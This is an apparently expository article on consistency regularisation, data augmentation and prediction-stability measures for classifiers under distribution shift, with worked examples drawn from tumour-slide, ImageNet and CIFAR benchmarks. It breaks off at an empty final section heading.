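# Consistency Regularisation under Simulated Domain Augmentations and Prediction Stability across Distribution Shift

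## Distribution shift, data augmentation and the idea of consistent predictions

Consistency regularisation trains a machine-learning model to keep its output the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter. During training, the model processes both an example and an altered copy, such as a photograph with shifted colours or a question in new wording. An extra term in the training objective penalises the difference between the two outputs. Engineers first used this method to build in simple knowledge, for instance that a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a slight rotation. Since about 2019, researchers have also chosen alterations that imitate conditions the model may meet after training, such as another hospital's equipment or another city's weather. They hope that a model whose predictions stay stable under these alterations will also be right under the real conditions.

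### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes so that pathologists can see the cells under a microscope, and the colours vary between laboratories. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned this variation into a test as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for evaluating models under realistic changes of setting. They took 50 slides of lymph node tissue from the Camelyon17 collection, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, and cut them into some 450,000 small patches. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Half the patches have such cancer at their centre, so guessing scores 50%.

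A neural network trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which the researchers had chosen because its slides looked the most different. The first two figures are probably slightly too high, because the 93.2% was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches, and the researchers also used the fourth hospital's data to decide when to stop training.

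To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. They attribute most of the variation between hospitals to staining. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe, in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, also point to the chemical fixation of the tissue and the imaging equipment.

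Each hospital here is a domain, which is a source of data with its own distribution, or probabilities of different images and labels occurring together. The training data mix three such distributions, while the test data come entirely from a hospital not used in training. This creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is used on. In-domain accuracy is measured on new examples from the training domains, and out-of-domain accuracy on domains held out of training.

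The network was trained by empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary method of minimising average loss over the training examples. For each labelled example, the model assigns a probability to the correct class. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. That average includes no examples from a fourth or fifth hospital. The shape and arrangement of the cells are label-determining features, which fix the correct label in every domain. The exact shade of the dye is a nuisance feature, which carries no reliable information about the label across domains. But if a certain shade happens to accompany tumours in the three training hospitals, relying on the shade can lower the network's average loss, just as relying on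 the cells can.

The training data may not determine which kind of network training produces. Over ten runs that differed only in their random seed, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of model on data from the same hospitals. Among the models with 95% in-domain accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

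### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

That scatter is unusual. Miller and colleagues examined more than 3,000 trained models and found that in-domain accuracy closely predicts out-of-domain accuracy on most of the datasets they studied. On a suitably stretched scale, the two fall near a straight line, with out-of-domain accuracy lower. One comparison used 219 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested on a newer set that other researchers had gathered in much the same way. The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation among those models.

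The line is awkward for anyone who claims to have made a model more robust, since any gain in ordinary accuracy tends to lift out-of-domain accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model A that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, next to a model B that scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, yet it loses 14 points to the shift where A loses 5. Their remedy is effective robustness, the out-of-domain accuracy above what a model's in-domain accuracy would predict:

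ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the trend fitted to models trained without special measures for robustness. Suppose that such models typically reach 68% on the shifted test if they score 80% on the standard test, and 79% if they score 90%. Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B has −3.

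More data of the same kind moves a model along the line without changing ρ, which Taori and colleagues found even when they cut ImageNet to 1/32 of its size. Training on a different kind of data can move a model above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) discusses the best-known case, CLIP, which learns from images and their captions and has high effective robustness.

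A high effective robustness, ρ, is not useful if the method that raises it makes the model less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist tiny worst-case changes to the pixels, using a test that counts the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. Effective robustness on one such test averaged 6.7 points, but among networks of one common design, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than their ordinary counterpart. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the out-of-domain accuracy with the method minus the accuracy without it.

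On the tumour slides, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy do not follow a linear trend, so effective robustness has no clear meaning and it makes more sense to compare out-of-domain accuracy over many training runs. Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation considerably narrowed the spread in accuracy at the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

### With and without data from the new domain

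Much of the research on consistency deals with domain adaptation, which is easier than the problem the tumour classifier faced, domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, developers train with unlabelled data from the domain where they will use the model. For example, a new hospital might send its scans before any pathologist has marked the tumours. The full Camelyon17 collection includes 950 such unlabelled slides from the same five hospitals. In domain generalisation, developers have no data from the new domain, labelled or unlabelled.

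The harder problem is often the realistic one. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency*, using the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer can hardly know in advance which city a customer will drive in, what the weather will be, or whether it will be day or night.

A consistency penalty needs no labels, so in domain adaptation developers can compute it on the new hospital's own scans, which include the real shift. In domain generalisation they have no data on the shift and must simulate it with artificial alterations. A consistency method that works well for adaptation may do so because it was trained on the real scans, so its results are weak evidence about whether simulated alterations would have worked as well.

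### What a classifier computes

Consistency methods also differ in which of a neural classifier's outputs they compare. All the layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers, called features. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives class probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

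Two inputs with equal features must have equal logits and therefore equal probabilities, but the reverse does not hold. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 3, about 0.88 and 0.12, because only the difference between the logits matters. Penalising differences in features is therefore stricter than penalising differences in probabilities, at least when the match is exact. Comparing predicted classes is looser still. If a change of colour lowers a patch's tumour probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted class stays the same although the model has become far less certain.

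### From altered copies to equal outputs

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as rotated, blurred or recoloured images. If the alteration doesn't change the right answer, the copy can take the original's label, and the two form a paired example. An alteration that imitates a new domain is a simulated shift. For example, a program might recolour a slide to look like one from another laboratory.

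Plain augmentation training adds the augmented copies and their labels to the training data. The loss compares the output for each version with the label, but no term compares the two outputs. Consistency training adds a consistency penalty that grows as the outputs for an example and its augmented copy move further apart.

The idea is older than modern deep learning. In the 1992 paper *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues argued that distorted copies are so similar to the originals that they add little new information and slow learning. They proposed training the network's response to the distortion directly. For a digit rotated by a tiny angle, they made a tangent vector by subtracting the original image from the rotated one, pixel by pixel, and dividing by the angle. This vector gives the direction in which the image changes as it rotates. Tangent propagation adds a weighted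 term to the ordinary error that pushes the network's rate of change along that direction towards zero. On a toy problem, fitting a curve with three flat stretches, the network reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for a network trained on extra points.

Two years later Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, worked out how the two approaches relate. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered copy, t for the target and f for the model. With squared error, the loss on the copy splits exactly:

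(t − f(x′))² = (t − f(x))² + (f(x′) − f(x))² − 2(t − f(x))(f(x′) − f(x))

The first term on the right-hand side is the ordinary loss on the original, and the second is a consistency penalty. The remaining product measures whether errors in fitting the data go together with changes in the model's output under the alteration. It averages to zero over the data if the model gives equal outputs on both versions, or if it gives the best possible prediction for each original. Plain augmentation training therefore includes an implicit consistency penalty. Leen showed that, for small alterations and a sufficiently flexible model, the strength of this penalty equals the variance of the alterations, whereas developers can set the strength of an explicit penalty separately. The equivalence breaks down for large alterations, and the change from one hospital's colours to another's may well be large.

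Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, widened the idea by perturbing the model as well as its input. They switched off random units in a network and penalised disagreement between the resulting versions. On fully labelled handwritten digits, this only matched dropout, the standard method of switching off units at random, with 1.08% error against 1.05%. The penalty's main advantage was that it also worked on unlabelled images, which made it useful for semi-supervised learning, where a few labelled examples accompany many unlabelled ones. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) traces the present technique to this semi-supervised literature.

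Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, were concerned that compressing, rescaling or cropping an image could change a network's output a great deal. They trained networks to keep their outputs stable under such processing, partly to find near-duplicate images. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later found that stability training performed as well as or better than data augmentation on specific transformations, and was more robust to distortions absent from training.

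By then researchers were aiming to handle unseen domains as well as known distortions. Yue and colleagues restyled artificial street scenes, some from a computer game, in the style of real photographs, and then tested their network on real streets. Training on the restyled copies helped even without a consistency penalty. They added one because, they argued, a network can otherwise learn the peculiarities of each style separately and fail on a style that lies between them. In the same year Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, used a consistency penalty against image corruptions that they had deliberately kept out of training.

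*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* tests models on naming the animals in photographs from camera traps at new locations, using a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Ordinary training scores 30.2, plain augmentation training with generic alterations 33.8, and the paper's own consistency method 36.4. A more sophisticated augmentation method raises the last two scores to 36.5 and 41.2, so the better augmentation helps about as much as the consistency penalty does.

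Stability under simulated shift may not carry over to real domains, which can differ in ways the simulation leaves out. Recolouring a slide changes only its colour, but a new hospital may also have a different scanner, older or sicker patients and a larger share of some rare cancer subtype. A network can give the same prediction under every recolouring and still be wrong about those patients.

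## What prediction stability measures and why it is not accuracy

Prediction stability is how rarely a model's predictions change when its input changes in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer. Every measure of it compares a model's outputs with one another, without using the correct label. This makes stability easy to measure, because unlabelled images are enough, but a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores as well as one that is consistently correct.

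### Counting flips

The simplest measure of prediction stability is the flip rate, the share of paired examples on which the predicted class changes. If a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and 50 of those labels change when the photographs are slightly brightened, its flip rate is 5%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a widely used test of this kind, ImageNet-P. They turned ImageNet photographs into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of alteration. In some sequences the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and in others it slowly tilts or brightens. The test compares the predicted class on each frame with the class on the frame before. Random noise does not build up from frame to frame, so in the noise sequences the comparison is with the clean photograph. For m sequences of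 n frames, the flip probability is

FP = (number of comparisons in which the class differs) / (m(n − 1))

The mean flip probability is the average of the flip probabilities for the ten alterations. CIFAR-10-P applies the same test to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

ImageNet-P results usually appear as a mean flip rate, which compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the model's flip probability on each alteration by AlexNet's, then average the ratios. A mean flip rate of 50% means that the model flips about half as often as AlexNet, not that half its predictions flip. In absolute terms, flips were more common than Hendrycks and Dietterich had expected. When a picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18, a standard network, switched class between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

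### Comparing probabilities

The flip rate misses changes like the earlier fall in a patch's tumour probability from 0.95 to 0.55. The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers them. Given two probability distributions p and q, with M as their average, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/M) + ½ Σ q log(q/M)

where each sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the distributions are equal and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. For this patch it is about 0.12. If the probability slips from 0.51 to 0.49 instead, the divergence is only 0.0002, yet the diagnosis has changed.

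Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, raised this objection and proposed effective invariance, which combines agreement with confidence:

EI = √(p̂ · p̂′) if the predicted class is the same on both versions, and 0 otherwise

Here p̂ and p̂′ are the probabilities the model gives its predicted class on the original and on the altered copy. The patch that went from 0.95 to 0.55 scores 0.72, and the one that went from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 0. A model's effective invariance is its average score over a test set.

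The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the model's confidence. Doubling every logit makes a classifier more confident and raises its effective invariance without changing any prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich left class probabilities out of their benchmark because models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### How flips limit the change in error

Stability does have one firm link to accuracy. Suppose that an alteration never changes the correct label. If the model predicts the same class on both versions of an example, it is either right on both or wrong on both. Writing e for the error on the originals and e′ for the error on the altered copies,

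e′ − e = P(right on original, wrong on copy) − P(wrong on original, right on copy)

Each of these events requires a flip, so their probabilities add up to at most the flip rate φ. Therefore, |e′ − e| ≤ φ.

A model with 10% error on the originals and a 5% flip rate gets 100 of 1,000 original images wrong and changes its answer on 50 of their copies. The error on the copies is 15% if all 50 flips turn correct answers into wrong ones, and 5% if they all turn wrong answers into correct ones. A flip from one wrong class to another, which is possible only with three or more classes, leaves the error unchanged.

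The bound holds only if the alteration preserves the label. If the alteration changes the correct label in a share δ of the pairs, the bound rises to φ + δ. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, checked label preservation for six mild alterations, such as a rotation of two degrees, using a vision-language model. The model assigned the original class to all 360 altered photographs and all 60 unaltered ones. Stronger alterations would have to be checked separately, since this test covered only mild ones.

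The bound also holds only for alterations whose flip rate has been measured. Kalita and Singh took networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave them a new last layer, and tested them on CIFAR-10. Increasing brightness by 10% flipped 2.8% of predictions, while recompressing the images as JPEGs flipped 21.7%, even though brightening changed the pixel values about twice as much. A low flip rate under brightening would therefore have been a poor guide to the flip rate under compression. For slides from a new hospital, flips can't be measured at all, because the slides are not altered copies of slides in the test set.

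The mean flip probability cannot replace φ either, because most ImageNet-P comparisons are between neighbouring frames, and small changes add up. A model that changes its prediction on 2% of the images at each step could, after thirty steps, give a different prediction than it gave at the start on up to 60% of them.

### Stable and wrong

A classifier that always answers "cat" never flips its prediction. On ten equally common classes, its error is 90%, but if it is fully confident, its effective invariance is 1, the maximum. The bound still holds because the error on altered copies is also 90%.

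A model's predictions can be stable without being accurate. According to *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022), networks with random, untrained weights can give invariant predictions, probably because they are insensitive to their input in general. In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) found that some of the worst models for outlining structures in microscope images looked highly consistent because they marked every pixel as part of the structure, or none.

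A model can also respond to its input and still make the same mistake under every alteration. Kalita and Singh found this on retinal scans with four possible diagnoses. Seven networks were right on only 57% to 66% of the scans, yet kept their prediction under 91% to 94% of the alterations. These stability figures are slightly inflated because the rotation left the tiny scans unchanged. The mix of classes was part of the cause. Healthy eyes made up 47% of the training scans and drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, only 8%, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. One network classified 12% of the drusen scans correctly, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

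To test that explanation, Kalita and Singh reproduced the failure by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from CIFAR-10's training set. The resulting classifier recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, but its predictions on them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. Correcting the retinal models for the difference in class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between their accuracy and their stability, and the rest is unexplained.

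Flips may also occur only on inputs the model already gets wrong. Suppose a ten-class model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and flips only on 50 of those, each time from one wrong class to another. Its error is 10% on both versions of the images. Training could remove every flip and still leave the error at 10%.

Real flips lean in this direction, for a reason that Kalita and Singh work out from the logits. Call the gap between the highest logit and the second highest the margin, γ. For the class to flip, the fall a in the winning logit and the rise b in the logit that overtakes it must together cover at least the margin, so

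γ ≤ a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change in the logits. Flips therefore tend to fall on images with small margins, which are also the images that classifiers most often get wrong. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction had moved less than a randomly chosen wrong one about 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

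On clean images, then, a flip mostly duplicates the information in the model's confidence. Noise was an exception. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and a stability-based score identified errors better than the margin did. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score only to other kinds of corruption, including stability barely improved it on noisy images.

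### Flips, errors and calibration after training

Training methods can move stability and accuracy in different directions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10, including their own AugMix, which mixes random alterations of an image and adds a consistency penalty. They also tested adversarial training, which prepares a network for worst-case pixel changes, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The figures below are averages over four network designs.

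| Training | Mean flip probability, CIFAR-10-P | Error, clean images | Calibration error, clean images | Calibration error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| CutMix | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 17.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 1.6% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Adversarial training halved the flips but more than tripled the error. If its 2.2% flip rate had been measured between originals and copies, the bound would put its error on the copies at 15.1% or more, and that of the less stable standard network at 9.7% or less. CutMix made the networks slightly more accurate but less stable. AugMix had the fewest flips with almost no change in accuracy, so greater stability need not reduce accuracy, but most of its benefit here does not show up in the clean error.

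On ImageNet-P, AugMix lowered the mean flip rate, measured relative to AlexNet, from 57.2% to 37.4%, and lowered the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Training on artistically restyled photographs lowered the mean flip rate only to 55.0% and raised the clean error to 27.2%. Network design can also affect stability and accuracy differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals inside a network, made one network more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small changes.

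The last two columns of the table concern calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence into groups of 100, took the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and computed the root mean square of these differences. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C and contain held-out distortions such as blur and fog.

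Under these distortions the standard networks' calibration error quadrupled, so their confidence became a much worse guide to when they were right. AugMix kept this error to 8.5%. On ImageNet, its calibration error also stayed roughly level as the corruptions grew more severe, even though it misclassified more images. This is useful in a hospital, where staff might send uncertain cases to a pathologist. But AugMix changes the training images as well as adding a penalty, so these results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty. Good calibration, like stability, is also not a form of accuracy. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes and reports 10% confidence is well calibrated.

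### Stability and accuracy across many models

Across existing models, stability and accuracy tend to rise together. Deng and colleagues measured the effective invariance of 150 ImageNet models, from older convolutional networks to recent transformers, by rotating images in 90-degree steps and by removing their colour. They used eight test sets. One was the standard ImageNet set, three were collected later in a similar way, and the other four contained sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs, and photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them, respectively.

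In the main comparison, the correlation between accuracy and effective invariance exceeded 0.915 for rotation and 0.84 for colour removal. On the two hardest sets, where more than half the models scored below 20%, it was above 0.88 for both alterations, although the ranking of models was less consistent. The correlation depended heavily on which stability measure was used. Jensen–Shannon divergence had a correlation with accuracy of −0.86 on the ordinary test set, negative because low divergence means high stability, but only between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted sets. The correlation for effective invariance stayed above 0.9 on all four sets.

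Such correlations do not show that making a model more stable would make it more accurate. The 150 models differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could improve both properties. The rotation result suggests this, because the sketches and renditions were not rotated, so stability under rotation was probably a sign of a generally better model. Deng and colleagues expect that networks designed to be rotation-invariant may not follow the trend. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is a more direct test because it changes the training and keeps the network designs the same, and there stability rose as accuracy fell.

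Deng and colleagues also compared 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation against three trained on more real images. The three had relatively high accuracy and invariance on all the test sets in the comparison, whereas the augmented versions departed from the general trend on the deliberately difficult photographs. More data therefore seemed to help more than augmentation. Deng and colleagues call this an initial observation, as it rests on only three models with more data. Five of the 14 "augmented" versions were in fact adversarially trained. The difficult photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which may have counted against versions trained on the same images as that network.

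### Predicting accuracy in a new domain

If the correlation held everywhere, a hospital could choose among models by measuring their stability on its own unlabelled scans. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea and nine other ways of predicting accuracy, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Its stability measure counts how often augmented copies of a test image receive the same class. The study ranked the models by this measure and compared the result with their ranking by true accuracy.

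The rank correlation between stability and accuracy was 0.82 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.86 on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. It fell to 0.54 on camera-trap photographs from new locations. On the tumour slides from the unfamiliar hospital it was −0.51, so the more stable models tended to be less accurate. It was −0.79 for chest X-rays of women who were ill, the group on which models usually do worst. Several methods that rely on confidence or on agreement between models also failed on the medical data, and the stability measure was among the four best overall.

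Yu and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident about certain groups. In a collection of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, models learn to associate hair colour with sex and confidently classify blond men as not blond. Cropping or recolouring the portrait does not break that association. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most such methods are limited because they take all their evidence from the model whose predictions the shift has biased. It adds a second, broadly trained model as a source of outside evidence.

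Kalita and Singh give another reason not to treat stability as a measure of accuracy. Among 13 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images predicted the models' ranking on corrupted images with a correlation of 0.99. After they accounted for clean accuracy, stability on clean images added almost nothing to the prediction.

Talks and colleagues had more success with microscope images, where they measured stability in the new domain itself. For models that outline mitochondria or cell nuclei, ranking by stability agreed well with ranking by true performance, with average rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.86. They then tried the same ranking on models that had been trained further on unlabelled images from the new domain, with a consistency penalty. The correlation was still above 0.8 on three of four datasets, but it was 0.24 on the fourth. There, some models had learned to outline the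 wrong structures, and the penalty had reinforced the mistake. An adaptation method without a consistency penalty lowered the correlation less, to 0.47.

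## The consistency objective and what it adds to training on augmented data

Since a consistency penalty never uses the correct label, developers combine it with a classification loss, which does. Write x for an original example, x′ for its altered copy and y for the label they share. The objective is

L = average of ℓ(x, y) + λ · average of D(x, x′)

Here ℓ is the classification loss, D measures how far the outputs on the two versions differ, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts. Plain augmentation training instead averages the classification loss over both versions:

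L = average of ½ℓ(x, y) + ½ℓ(x′, y)

Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.4 on its altered copy. Plain augmentation training pushes the 0.4 towards 1, whatever the model's output on the original. The consistency penalty pushes the two probabilities together, so the model could reduce it by lowering the 0.9 or by raising the 0.4. The classification loss on the original discourages lowering the 0.9, because the loss increases as that probability falls. Without that loss, a model could minimise the penalty by giving every input the same output.

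### The weight and the target

With λ at zero, the model learns from the originals alone. As λ grows without limit, the penalty becomes a strict requirement that the outputs on the two versions be equal. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested several values of λ in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. They took 10,000 photographs from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset and made seven copies of each with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations such as rotation and colour changes. The networks trained with the penalty used labels only for the originals. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 62.8% at λ = 0, 68.6% at 1, 70.6% at 5, 70.5% at 10 and 68.7% at 20. Plain augmentation training, which also used the labels on the copies, reached 69.4%, so the penalty did better only at λ = 5 and λ = 10.

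The consistency penalty rarely needs a very large weight λ. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) show this in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* by comparing the trained network with one whose parameters are all zero. The zero network gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K, so its classification loss is log K and its penalty is zero. A network that minimises the objective cannot have a higher total loss, so its average penalty is at most (log K)/λ. With ten classes and λ = 100, this bound is 0.023.

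A large consistency weight λ can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, a model answered questions about photographs and about altered copies that lacked an object irrelevant to the question. Raising λ made the model keep up to 98% of its correct answers on the copies, but lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. The paper also gives a convergence bound that worsens in proportion to λ, which may be one reason accuracy falls at high weights.

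Developers can also choose whether the penalty adjusts both predictions or only the one on the altered input. Adjusting both may pull a good prediction on the original input towards a bad one on the altered input. To prevent this, a developer can compute the target with a fixed copy of the model and update only the model that processes the altered input. A common variant, the mean teacher, updates the copy slowly by setting its weights to a running average of the model's recent weights. With either method, if the copy's prediction is wrong, the penalty pushes the model towards that error.

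The benefit of such a target varies with the setting. *GMM-COMET* (2026) uses a mean teacher to adapt a model to a series of new domains. Removing its consistency losses clearly hurt performance on CIFAR-100-C, which had many short sequences of differently corrupted photographs in succession, but made little or no difference on DomainNet, which has fewer and larger domains.

### Which outputs to compare

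Researchers have tried many forms of D. In the table below, p stands for the class probabilities, z for the logits and f for the features, and a prime marks the altered copy. The index c runs over classes and u over features, y is the true class, and w_uy is the last-layer weight on feature u in the logit for the true class.

| Penalty | Formula for one paired example |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ_c p_c log(p_c / p′_c) |
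| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p, M) + ½ KL(p′, M), with M = ½(p + p′) |
| Squared logit difference | Σ_c (z_c − z′_c)² |
| Squared feature difference | Σ_u (f_u − f′_u)² |
| True-class probability matching | (p_y − p′_y)² |
| True-class logit matching | (z_y − z′_y)² |
| Logit attribution matching | Σ_u (f_u w_uy − f′_u w_uy)² |
| DAIR | (√ℓ(x, y) − √ℓ(x′, y′))² |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.55 in one order and 0.75 in the other. It grows without limit as the second distribution's probability for a class approaches zero while the first's remains high. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the same two predictions is 0.15 in either order, and because it has an upper limit, a single badly distorted copy cannot dominate the objective.

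Matching logits is stricter than matching probabilities. In the earlier example, both divergences between logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) are zero, but the squared logit difference is 3² + 3² = 18. Matching features also constrains features that are not used to recognise the true class.

That strictness is a problem when an alteration preserves the evidence for one class but not for others. A program that pastes a deer onto a new background may remove a bird that was in the old one. The label "deer" is still correct, but the outputs for "bird" should change. True-class matching avoids this problem by ignoring the other classes.

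*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* proposes logit attribution matching, which penalises differences between the original and the augmented copy in how much each feature contributes to the true-class logit. Suppose a network recognises deer from two features, each with a weight of 1. Their values are 3 and 1 on the original and 1 and 3 on the copy. The deer logit is 4 both times, so true-class logit matching gives a penalty of zero, although each feature's contribution has changed. Logit attribution matching gives (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8. A third feature that responds to birds and has no weight for deer could change without adding to the penalty.

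The formula can also be written as Σ_u (f_u − f′_u)² w_uy², so training can reduce this sum either by shifting weight away from features that change under the alteration or by stabilising the features on which the class depends most.

### Alterations that change the correct answer

All the penalties that compare outputs directly assume that augmentation leaves the correct output unchanged, which is not always true. If an editing program removes one of two zebras from a photograph, the answer to "How many zebras are there?" changes from 2 to 1, and a model that gave the same answer for both versions would be wrong on at least one.

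Huang and colleagues designed DAIR, short for data augmented loss invariant regularisation, for cases where an edit changes the label. It penalises the difference between the model's losses on the two versions, each computed from that version's own label, y or y′. With the usual logarithmic loss, this encourages the model to give "2" on the original about the same probability as "1" on the edited copy. DAIR adds this penalty to the classification loss on both versions. When the label stays the same, DAIR is related to true-class matching, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class.

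For the same gap between losses, the square roots make the penalty smaller when both losses are high, as they might be early in training. Losses of 4 and 3 on the two versions give a penalty of 0.07, while losses of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1. The model can therefore learn the task first and become consistent later. A variant that used the plain difference in losses failed on some of the paper's tests, where heavy penalty weights reduced the model to guessing.

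Huang and colleagues tested DAIR on a dialogue system that tracks what a user wants, such as a train to a particular town. The system had memorised place names in its training data. To counter this, they scrambled the letters of the names in the training dialogues, turning "cambridge" into "bmcedrgia", and changed the correct outputs to match. They tested the system on dialogues with place names that were not in its training data, and counted a turn as correct only if every tracked item was right. Accuracy was 48.4% with ordinary training, 53.1% with plain augmentation and 56.1% with DAIR. With a KL penalty, accuracy fell to 40.5%, because the penalty trained the system to give the same output whichever place the user named.

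On questions whose answers changed when an object was removed, DAIR raised accuracy only from 48.3% with plain augmentation to 49.8%, but it made predictions much more consistent. When the model was right on the original photograph, it was also right on the edited version 72% of the time with DAIR, compared with 56% with plain augmentation and 35% with the KL penalty.

### AugMix step by step

In AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues use a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Long sequences of alterations give variety but can leave an image unrecognisable, so AugMix gets its variety by blending several short sequences.

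1. The program draws three operations at random from a list that includes rotation, sideways shifts and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. It decides at random whether to apply only the first, the first two or all three, one after another. Operations that come in different strengths get a random strength each time.
2. It repeats this twice more, always starting from the original image, which gives three altered images.
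3. It blends the three pixel by pixel, using three random weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution whose default setting makes every such combination equally likely.
4. It blends the result with the original image. The original's share comes from a Beta distribution, which by default makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
5. It repeats the whole procedure to make a second altered copy.

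Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 180, 90 and 240 in the three altered images. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 165. If the original's share is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 165 = 179.

The model then processes the original and both copies. The classification loss applies only to the original, and the penalty is a three-way Jensen–Shannon divergence:

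JS(p₁, p₂, p₃) = ⅓ [KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M) + KL(p₃, M)], with M = ⅓(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

If a model for a two-class problem predicts (0.9, 0.1) on the original, (0.8, 0.2) on the first copy and (0.4, 0.6) on the second, the average M is (0.7, 0.3). The three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.11 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. AugMix multiplies this by 12, giving a weighted penalty of about 1.3. If the first class is correct, the classification loss on the original is only 0.11, so nearly all of the total loss comes from the disagreement between predictions. Had the second copy also received (0.8, 0.2), the weighted penalty would have been about 0.10, roughly equal to the classification loss.

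Using one altered copy worked less well than using two, and a third added little. The penalty makes training take more computation, because the model processes about three times as many images for each labelled example.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

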